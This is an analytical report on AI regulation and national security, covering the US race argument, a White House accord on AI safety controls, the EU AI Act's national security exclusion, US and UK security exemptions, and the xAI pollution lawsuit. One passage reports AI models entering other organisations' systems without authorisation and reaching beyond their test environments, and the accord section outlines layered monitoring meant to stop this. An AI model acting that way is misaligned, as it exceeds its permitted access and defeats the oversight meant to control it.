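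OpenAI changed its emphasis within fifteen months. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Executive Order 14409, names cyberattacks, biological misuse and AI autonomy among the threats to national security, and proposes a federal framework to deal with them. In a commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, lists severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and a "procurement gate" among the proposal's main requirements, but objects that these depend on groundwork the proposal does not spell out. A federal framework might also suit OpenAI if it replaced the state laws the company had complained about.

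Evidence that companies made the race argument does not show that the argument changed policy. Trump had revoked Biden's order weeks before the submissions arrived. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that by autumn 2026 some industry leaders were asking for federal regulation and Trump was ruling it out. This is hard to reconcile with Abiri's view that the belief survives partly because companies want freedom from oversight. The argument also did not stop California, New York or Illinois from regulating AI.

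### Would regulation lose the race?

The race argument assumes that a lead gained by moving fast will last. Abiri disputes this with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs.

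Those figures are now old, but the best openly released models, which are Chinese, still trail the leading American models by only some months. Even a short lead can matter. Abiri repeats an industry estimate that AI capabilities double every six months, which would leave a country six months behind with half its rival's capability.

The race argument also depends on rules slowing companies down. Most of Abiri's evidence against this comes from other industries. Young financial firms that joined a supervised trial scheme run by the British regulator raised 15% more money. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set fixed deadlines and gave the regulator more resources. One survey that the article uses as evidence about AI asked investors about digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrencies.

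The drug example also supports the race argument, because a ten-month review would use up most of a lead measured in months. So does the case of Baidu, a Chinese company that held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri uses this delay to show that China regulates AI too, which is a good answer to the fear that only American companies would carry the burden. But it is also evidence that requiring approval before release delays products. The race argument is therefore strongest against licensing. It is much weaker against the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require companies to publish, report or undergo audits but not to wait for permission.

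Finally, Abiri disputes the idea that moving fast without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri predicts cyberattacks and misinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Some of this has started to happen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments. Nobody can say whether regulation would have prevented these incidents, but they weaken the case for postponing safeguards until after the race.

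### Security language and safety duties

The choice between security and safety would matter less if the two went together in American proposals. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* offers a partial test by scoring 91 selected policies, nearly all American, from 0 to 100 on five themes. Its software splits each document into 200-word passages, measures how close each passage is in meaning to 31 written criteria, and keeps the best match for each criterion. Each theme's score is a weighted average of those matches.

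The twenty policies that the researchers chose as examples of safety policy average 54.7 on national security and 53.3 on safety, so proposals about safety contain at least as much security language as safety language. The paper's nineteen national security policies contain less safety language than security language. Averaging their scores gives about 50 on national security and 42 on safety, hardly more than the 41 on safety for the paper's industrial policy documents.

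The choice of policies explains part of this overlap. Seven of the twenty safety policies are passages from the AI Action Plan, including one on building high-security data centres. Both themes also cover cyberattacks, so some overlap was certain. The tables appear to contain at least one error, since three different export and security measures have identical detailed scores.

A more basic limit is that the scores measure whether a document discusses a subject, not whether it imposes a duty. The software cannot tell a clause that requires safety tests from one that exempts a company from them. Trump's order against state AI laws counts as a safety policy in the set. The paper is evidence that American safety proposals use the language of security, but it is not reliable evidence of whether security measures include safety duties.

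The method also misses anything secret. One anonymous national security expert urged the researchers to drop the security theme, partly because of the field's "we can't tell you how" approach.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, cites security concerns to justify safeguards that companies have no legal duty to adopt. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, began thinking about such a pact at a state dinner the week before. He then drafted it, according to accounts collected in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). If so, he wrote the standards that his own company and its rivals would promise to meet. President Trump signed with Zuckerberg and leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part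 of SpaceX. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The signatories promised four layers of control, as quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. First, each company monitors its own models and uses controls to stop them hacking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

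Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will "codify these steps into laws or regulations". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

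Nothing published by early October gave the Super Intelligence Force a role in enforcing the accord. Its reported charter combines both uses of the security frame. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, members are to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and hacking, and also to report on the consequences of excessive regulation.

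The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the six companies. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce its plans for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording is softer for the last layer, an independent board committee, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by the end of January, according to the statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

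The public can read the accord, which Trump posted on his social network, and the December deadlines, which the White House posted on X. The companies have also promised to announce their plans for their controls. But under the accord, the auditors' findings go to each company's own board, with no promise to publish them. The government has not published its separate voluntary framework for reviewing models either. A coalition asked Trump to release it in a September letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation put online (ARI, 2026).

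The accord moves faster than the law, since its auditors are due a year before the Illinois audits become compulsory. However, the companies choose the accord's auditors and are due to hire them a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will check.

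## The national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The national security exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act removes a system from the Act's scope entirely, so none of the Act's rules apply to it, including the outright bans.

### What Article 2(3) covers

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body a state chooses to do the work. The main exclusion covers AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act also excludes systems that are not on the European market if people in the EU use their results exclusively for those purposes. An intelligence service could therefore buy matches from a foreign company's database of faces scraped from the internet, although Article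 5 bans AI tools that build such databases by untargeted scraping.

The word "exclusively" sets the main limit on the exclusion. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret this limit, but they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a company that offers the same face-recognition system to both police forces and intelligence services must make it comply with the Act, because the system is "dual use". An intelligence service that buys the system may still use it without complying with the Act.

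Whether the Act applies to a system can also change with its use. If an army lends a system to a relief agency or the police, the Act applies, and the new user must check that the system complies before using it. Moving a system out of the Act's scope is much easier. Under Recital 24, the part of the preamble that deals with the exclusion, the Act stops applying to a system sold for civilian or police work once someone uses it for national security, with or without modification. The Act does not require anyone to record the change.

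The exclusion depends on the purpose an AI system is used for, so the type of body using it doesn't matter. A private contractor that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency is excluded along with the agency. A defence ministry that used AI to pick canteen staff would presumably have to follow the Act's rules on hiring. The Commission considers that the Act covers police work, even when officers are guarding against threats to public security, and the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

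### The treaty and the court

The member states base their legal argument on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. *Recital 24*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses that article to justify every exclusion. It also justifies the exclusion for armed forces on the grounds that international law is the better framework. It justifies the exclusion for intelligence work on the basis of the services' operational needs and the national rules that already govern them.

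The Court of Justice had taken a narrower view of Article 4(2) in two judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to pass bulk communications data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep data on everyone's communications. Several governments argued that these laws fell outside EU law because they served national security. The Court held that the aim of protecting national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable", and that EU privacy rules applied because the laws placed duties on private companies. Only measures that a state carries out itself, without imposing such duties, fell outside those rules. The Court still let governments order general data retention for a limited time, under independent review, when they face a serious threat to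 national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable.

Article 2(3) does not keep the distinction the Court had drawn between states and companies. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes that the provision therefore arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act because it is part of the EU's primary law.

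A judge could accept both the Court's 2020 judgments and Article 2(3). The judgments stopped governments from exempting themselves from EU laws that already applied to them, whereas in the AI Act the EU's own legislators decided how far a new law should reach. No treaty article obliges them to regulate every AI system.

The case law does more to limit what counts as "national security". The Court's definition covers the essential functions of the state and activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. It later held that road safety and the organisation of the courts fall outside this definition. It also distinguishes a threat to national security, which must be unusually serious, from the general and permanent risk of disorder or crime. A government therefore could not bring ordinary policing under national security by relabelling it, at least if the question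 reached a judge. Vogiatzoglou points out that the distinction is hard to apply because a developer selling a system cannot know how serious a future threat will be. It is also hard to apply because police and intelligence services increasingly work together.

Data protection law covers some of what the AI Act excludes. It has its own national security exclusion, but the 2020 case law limits that exclusion to purely governmental work. Vogiatzoglou argues that if an intelligence service feeds its software footage from a shopping centre's cameras, EU data protection law applies because a private company collected the images, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies with it. The AI Act's duties on testing, documentation and registration would still not apply.

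### How the clause got in

The Commission's draft of April 2021 excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, added the national security exclusion. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, compares the Commission's draft with a compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the Council in the second half of 2021, and proposes an amendment to narrow what the Act would exclude.

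The idea of extending the exclusion to private bodies was slightly older. According to Vogiatzoglou, the governments responded to the 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net* by seeking an almost identical clause in a draft regulation on electronic privacy in 2021, which never became law. The AI Act gave them another chance to obtain through legislation what the court had denied them. France had an obvious interest in such a clause because its data retention law was at issue in the case.

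French diplomats pressed hard for the clause. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), published by the journalism group Investigate Europe, analyses more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France. Someone on the European Parliament's side of the talks told the reporters that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

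These documents are strong evidence of what France wanted but weaker evidence that it invented the clause, since the ambassador asked the others to keep wording already in the text, and eight governments agreed. The article also overstates the consequences when it suggests that police could now freely watch climate protests if they had national security concerns. The Commission's guidelines, published two weeks later, place police work under the Act. To avoid the Act's rules, a government would have to claim that a protest threatened the basic structures of the state. That claim would be hard to defend in court, but a government could act on it for a long time before anyone outside found out.

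### Narrower exceptions for police, migration and border bodies

The Act applies to police and border agencies, with exceptions in particular articles. Most of the political fight over surveillance concerned these exceptions, and people often confuse them with Article 2(3).

The best-known rule concerns live biometric identification, in which software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a database. Article 5 bans the police from using it in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must also have passed its own law allowing these uses, and the police must get approval from a court or an independent authority before each one. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if it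 is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and report each use to the regulators. Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs that let them decline some of these rules.

Governments argued over the scope of this ban in November 2023. Maggiore and colleagues report that France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of crimes; the final list has sixteen. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones and got much of what it asked for, because the preamble to the final Act does not count prisons and border control areas as "publicly accessible spaces". The ban on software that infers emotions covers workplaces and schools but not police stations or border posts. Article 50 generally requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot or when software is reading their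 emotions, but it makes exceptions for systems that the law permits for detecting crime.

Other exceptions limit what the public can find out. Suppliers and public authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is public. Under Article 49(4), however, systems for biometrics, policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a "secure non-public section" that only the Commission and certain national regulators can see, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. These entries are also shorter. They include the supplier's name, the system's purpose and the countries where it is on sale, but not the description of its data and operating logic, the details of its certificate or the summary of the user's assessment of its effect on fundamental rights. Regulators therefore learn less from the database about a police system than the public learns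 about software for sorting job applications, though they can still demand the full documents from the supplier.

In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can also start using a high-risk system before it has passed the usual checks. The supplier or user must complete the checks afterwards, as Lydia Belkadi of KU Leuven explains in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*. In the same article, Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office says governments may make the Act's rules stricter but not looser, though she concedes "a tiny bit of margin in practice" because national authorities enforce the rules.

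Police officials helped to write some of these exceptions. According to *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, a body of national police officials called the European Clearing Board worked extensively to weaken the Act's safeguards. Statewatch drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, in which police forces claimed credit for many of the exceptions. The claim fits the final text, though lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence. Statewatch warns of a "silicon curtain of secrecy" around police AI. It also describes plans for a shared store of police data for training AI, and a proposal to turn eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's police and migration databases, into a "centre of excellence" for police AI. The consultancy Deloitte first suggested the centre, and the agency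 later dropped the plan without any public debate.

Statewatch overstates two gaps in the Act. Article 111 gives AI components of the EU's large databases, which hold records on visas, asylum seekers and border crossings, until 31 December 2030 to comply, but only if they were in service before August 2027. Other older systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, and the bans in Article 5 apply throughout. Statewatch instead describes a total exemption until at least 2031 for high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities. The Act also gives visa applicants abroad few rights of their own, but the authority that handles their applications must still meet its duties as a user of high-risk AI, contrary to Statewatch's claim that the Act offers these applicants no protection.

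### What the 2026 omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote other parts of Article 2 but left paragraph 3, Article 49(4) and the special deadline for the large databases unchanged.

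It did postpone the main duties for high-risk police and border systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national regulators, and did not mention security. The postponement also covers systems for schools and employers. However, it means that more systems will qualify for the longer deadline given to older systems. A police force that installs face-matching software in the autumn of 2027 can now wait until August 2030 to comply, unless the supplier significantly changes the design in the meantime.

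Two smaller changes reduce what outsiders can learn. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights could previously request documents directly under the Act. They must now go through the national regulator, although they keep any direct powers under other laws. The omnibus also deleted a field from the register entries for systems that belong to a sensitive category but that their suppliers have judged not to be high-risk. The field listed the countries where the system was on the market, and Article 49(4) still refers to it, apparently through a drafting oversight. For a police system of this kind, even the restricted register no longer records where it is in use.

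The omnibus also added bans on AI systems for making images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. Authorities that need to generate abuse images lawfully to investigate crime can rely on a defence in national law.

### One face-matching system, three users

Suppose a European company sells software that compares faces on camera with a list of wanted people. Its customers are a city police force, a border agency and an intelligence service, which uses the software to follow suspected foreign agents. Because the company sells for policing as well as intelligence, it must make the product comply with the Act for all three. The customers' own duties under the Act differ greatly.

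| | Intelligence service | Police force | Border agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Act cover the use? | No, if the purpose is exclusively national security | Yes | Yes |
| Live search of faces in a street | No limit under the Act | Banned, with three exceptions that need outside approval | Same ban, if the search is for law enforcement |
| Live search at a border checkpoint | No limit under the Act | Outside the ban; high-risk duties apply | Outside the ban; high-risk duties apply |
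| Search of recorded footage for a suspect | No limit under the Act | Must request outside approval beforehand or within 48 hours, except for a first identification based on evidence | Same rule in a criminal investigation |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | None | Required | Required |
| Entry in the EU register | None | Non-public section | Non-public section |
| What the person may learn | Whatever national law provides | Whatever police data protection law provides | That the agency used high-risk AI in a decision about them |
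| What the public may learn | Whatever national law provides | Yearly totals of live searches | No regular report on this use |

The rules on live searches have applied since February 2025. Most of the other rules start in December 2027 for new systems and in August 2030 for older ones. The agency's electronic gates, which only compare a traveller's face with their passport photograph, are not high-risk.

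If the intelligence service lends the police its own copy of the software for a murder case, that copy comes under the Act and the police must follow all the rules that apply to them. The position is less clear if the service runs the search itself and passes on a name. The Commission's examples address what happens to a system but not to its results. The exclusion should not apply, because the purpose is a criminal investigation, which is police work. But only people working for the service and the police would know that the search took place, and those two bodies would have to admit it.

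### Security inside a market law

Most scholarship on the EU's digital rules treats them as market regulation. Daniel Mügge, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) that this view is incomplete, because security concerns influence regulation and regulation also extends into security. He wrote while the AI Act was still under negotiation, and the final text contains examples of both.

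Most of the AI Act rests on the EU's power to regulate the single market, but governments added a security exclusion, a register closed to the public and separate rules for the police. The Act also applies market rules to security work. Police forces and Frontex, which had never had to meet product rules for their analytical software, now have to assess it, register it and in some cases get a judge's approval to use it. A firm that wants to sell one product to both police and intelligence agencies must build it to civilian standards. The Act's effect on security work helps to explain why ambassadors from governments focused on internal security spent so much effort on a product law.

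### The arguments over the exclusion

Governments defend the exclusion by arguing that the treaty leaves national security to them and that they answer for it to their own parliaments and courts. They also argue that a list of the systems an intelligence service uses would reveal to an adversary which products to study and attack. The exclusion does not legalise anything that national law forbids. The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker, a critic of state algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that for this reason he expected the exemptions to have little practical effect.

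Critics reply that national oversight is uneven and that "national security" is a vague term. The EUobserver opinion article *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'* objects that the term has no strict, agreed definition, which leaves any exemption open to abuse. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal, in which several European governments used the software and invoked national security to keep EU investigators away. Vogiatzoglou also expects some states to try to stretch the term to cover border management. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel adds that national remedies usually arrive after the harm, and that the people affected often cannot complain or are afraid to.

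The need for secrecy does not justify an exclusion as broad as governments claim. The police also need to keep their methods secret, and for them the legislators created a register that only regulators can access. The legislators could have done the same for intelligence services. The governments' real objection must be to any scrutiny by the Commission or an independent regulator, which is a dispute over who holds power. Article 4(2) supports that objection much better than it supports exempting private contractors too.

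The worst known dispute over police face recognition has so far not involved the exclusion. In 2025 Hungary made it an offence to take part in Pride events and used face recognition against protesters, which may breach Article 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. Civil liberties groups asked the Commission to act against Hungary, which had not invoked national security. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5's bans a year after they took effect, so Hungary may have had little reason to claim an exemption.

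Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exclusion will matter more as a show of power than in daily use, because intelligence services depend on commercial suppliers and few companies will find it profitable to build a separate product that ignores the Act. That is plausible for accuracy and security standards, which a supplier builds into the software. But the safeguards that matter most for face recognition, such as a judge's approval or a limit on whom the operator may search for, bind the user. An intelligence service can run a fully compliant system without any of them.

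## Security exemptions in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Council of Europe treaty

American rules on the government's own use of AI have excluded national security work from the beginning. In December 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which told agencies to list the AI they used and to follow a set of principles, but did not apply to AI in defence or national security systems. Later administrations rewrote almost everything else in these rules but kept that exclusion.

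### The American rules on government AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. It required agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI and has a shorter list of minimum practices. Neither memorandum applies to AI that is part of a "national security system".

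The US definition of a "national security system" comes from a law on information security that is older than any AI policy. It covers systems used for intelligence work, military command and weapons, and systems that hold classified information, whether an agency or a contractor runs them. It excludes ordinary payroll and personnel software, so the Pentagon's payroll system comes under the OMB rules. However, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish the yearly list of AI uses that other agencies do.

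President Biden's officials wrote a second set of rules for the excluded systems. National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), of October 2024, came with a classified annex and a public framework. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, inferring a person's religion from biometric data alone, and taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses it set minimum practices, such as testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those practices, but not the bans, for a particular use if, for instance, they would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

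This second set of rules outlasted Biden's presidency by more than sixteen months, until President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because the law already forbids unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum has no framework like the old one to tell agencies how to protect rights. It also points out that the memorandum promises to protect the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections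 also cover noncitizens in the United States.

Some of the lost detail could return, because the memorandum gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from several agencies, 90 days to write a policy on AI in these systems. President Trump had to re-establish the committee that same month, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. The policy should be as consistent as possible with the civilian rules in M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If officials follow that instruction closely, intelligence agencies could end up with rules quite close to those of civilian departments. But the memorandum does not require them to publish the policy, and it called for a new classified annex by the same deadline in early September, so outsiders may be unable to find out which limits now apply.

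A waiver under NSM-25 released an agency from safety practices, while one under the new memorandum, NSPM-11, lets an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier may be able to switch off or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. An agency head can keep such a company on for up to a year and must tell two White House advisers in writing.

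Departments outside the exclusion can also have broad waivers. The Department of Homeland Security's directive on AI, in force since September 2026, bans improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. But the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including the bans, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that such a waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date and need not be reported to Congress or the public. Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy. For someone under surveillance, a waiver could have the same effect as an exclusion.

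### The British exemptions and the AI Security Institute

Britain has no general AI law, so the relevant security exemptions are in older information laws and a newer policy, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Under the standard, central government bodies publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with the public directly. They can withhold details on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, including national security. The standard is not statutory, so no regulator can fine a department that publishes nothing.

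The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has two security exemptions. Section 23 covers information that comes from or relates to listed security bodies, including MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. This exemption is absolute, so the department holding the information does not have to show that publishing it would do harm. Section 24 covers other information that must stay secret to safeguard national security, and here the department must weigh the public interest in disclosure. A minister can sign a certificate to support either exemption, and the requester can challenge the certificate before a tribunal.

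The Data Protection Act 2018 gives the intelligence services a separate, lighter set of rules. It also lets other bodies set aside most data protection duties where national security requires it, and a minister's certificate is again conclusive evidence that it does. The police originally had a narrower exemption, which let them restrict certain rights, such as a person's right to see their own file. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with an exemption from most of their duties, though they must still process data lawfully. The 2025 Act also lets a minister designate police bodies to handle data jointly with the intelligence services under the intelligence services' rules.

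None of these laws treats the AI Security Institute as a security agency. The institute moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, but both are ordinary departments, and its 2025 name change did not add it to the section 23 list. Anyone can send it a freedom of information request. The transparency standard hardly applies to the institute because it tests companies' models and does not make decisions about members of the public.

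However, one of the institute's partners, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of GCHQ, so anything it gives the institute falls under section 23, even if it is harmless. Test results that could help an attacker would probably fall under section 24. Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and the Act also protects commercial interests and information received in confidence. Those two exemptions may matter as much as the security ones when a request concerns a particular company's model.

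### What the Council of Europe treaty leaves out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the opening day, though the treaty binds only those that ratify it. Article 3 treats national security differently from defence.

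Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required to apply" the Council of Europe convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. The paragraph adds the understanding that such activities will comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence matters altogether, with no such condition. This follows the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which excludes national defence from its work.

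For a European intelligence service, the remaining duty comes mainly from the European Convention on Human Rights, which all members of the Council of Europe have joined. It allows a government to interfere with privacy for national security only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had breached the right to privacy because it lacked adequate safeguards, though it accepted that bulk interception could be lawful in principle. Jurić (2024), in *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes*, expects the court to play a major role in this field. Jurić also thinks data protection law will have the most direct effect on AI in security work, at least where private companies handle the data.

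The same duty is much weaker for the United States, which has not joined the European convention and has usually interpreted its main civil rights treaty as not binding it outside its own territory.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is looser than its agreement on personal data, as updated in 2018. The updated agreement allows national security exceptions only if they have a legal basis and are necessary and proportionate. It also requires independent review of security and defence work, which the AI treaty does not.

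### From agencies to their suppliers

All these regimes let some private companies benefit from a security exemption. The American definition of a national security system includes systems that contractors run, and the EU exclusion applies whatever type of body does the work. In those cases the company does the security work itself. In June 2026 the US Justice Department made a much less direct connection, between missile strikes on Iran and gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi.

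The turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre across the state line in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI owns and uses to develop its Grok models. The Pentagon uses a version called Grok Gov in its targeting software. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech, alleging that the turbines lacked the permits and pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires. By mid-May there were 57 turbines. An expert for the plaintiffs calculated that they could emit 5,300 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, the most of any source in the region, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration defends Musk's xAI data centers in court*.

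This was a citizen suit, which Congress created so that private people could enforce the Act when officials did not. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury.

On 15 June the government asked to join the case as a plaintiff alongside the NAACP and then to dismiss it. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit as of right, and that a party joining this way has the powers of an original plaintiff, including the power to drop the case before the defendant has answered it. It also argues that because the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law, the government's decision to drop the case must end it for the NAACP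 too.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made the security argument in a sworn declaration. He called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security" and said the model had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He said limits on energy or computing capacity, such as those the NAACP wanted, could severely affect many of the Pentagon's tools. He also said Grok was one of three models suitable for critical work on secret networks, so the Pentagon had two others. The injunction would have lasted only until xAI obtained its permits and installed the controls.

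But the government did not ask the judge to weigh any of this. In its motion, it argues that its reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case", because courts should not review a decision against enforcement. On that theory, the government could end a citizen suit for any reason. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, lists conflict with federal priorities or the public interest as other possible grounds. So the case tests presidential power at least as much as it tests a security exemption.

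The motion may also reflect favouritism. AP's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026) notes that Musk gave more to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, told AP that the motion was a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies". A department spokesperson denied favouring any company. Nobody outside the government can settle the motive, but *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, a commentary from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), says the United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue for dismissal.

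The Clean Air Act already contained security exemptions, but the government used neither of the two closest to this case. The president can exempt a federal agency's own source of pollution for a year at a time if that is in the country's "paramount interest", and must report the exemption to Congress. The president can also exempt any plant, including a private one, from limits on toxic pollutants for up to two years, but only if national security requires it and the technology to meet the limits is not available. Mother Jones' *Grok Is More Important Than Clean Air, DOJ Says* (2026) compares the xAI motion to the old practice of exempting military bases from pollution rules. Congress narrowed that practice in 1977, when it made federal facilities follow state permit rules. An army base that wanted to run unpermitted turbines would therefore need a presidential exemption, while under the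 Justice Department's theory xAI needed only the department's decision not to enforce the law.

### What the court has decided

Chief US District Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on 19 October but refused to dismiss the suit. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would let the government end a citizen suit by itself, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Officials can block such a suit only by bringing their own enforcement case and pursuing it diligently, and the Environmental Protection Agency had brought none. Brown also said the court did not consider the national security concerns relevant. She ruled on the law and did not decide whether Stanley's claims about Grok were true.

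Four days later the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case could not continue over its objection. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that this claim again quotes Stanley on national security. On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that its turbines, which sit on trailers, were "mobile sources" that needed no permit. Mississippi's environmental agency had accepted that they were temporary, but Brown held that they were not mobile sources under the state's plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). In the same ruling, Brown rejected the argument that citizen suits take power from the president, reasoning that the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves.

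On 30 November the government asked Brown for permission to appeal (Setty 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and as of the end of October had not ruled on the request to shut down the turbines in the meantime.

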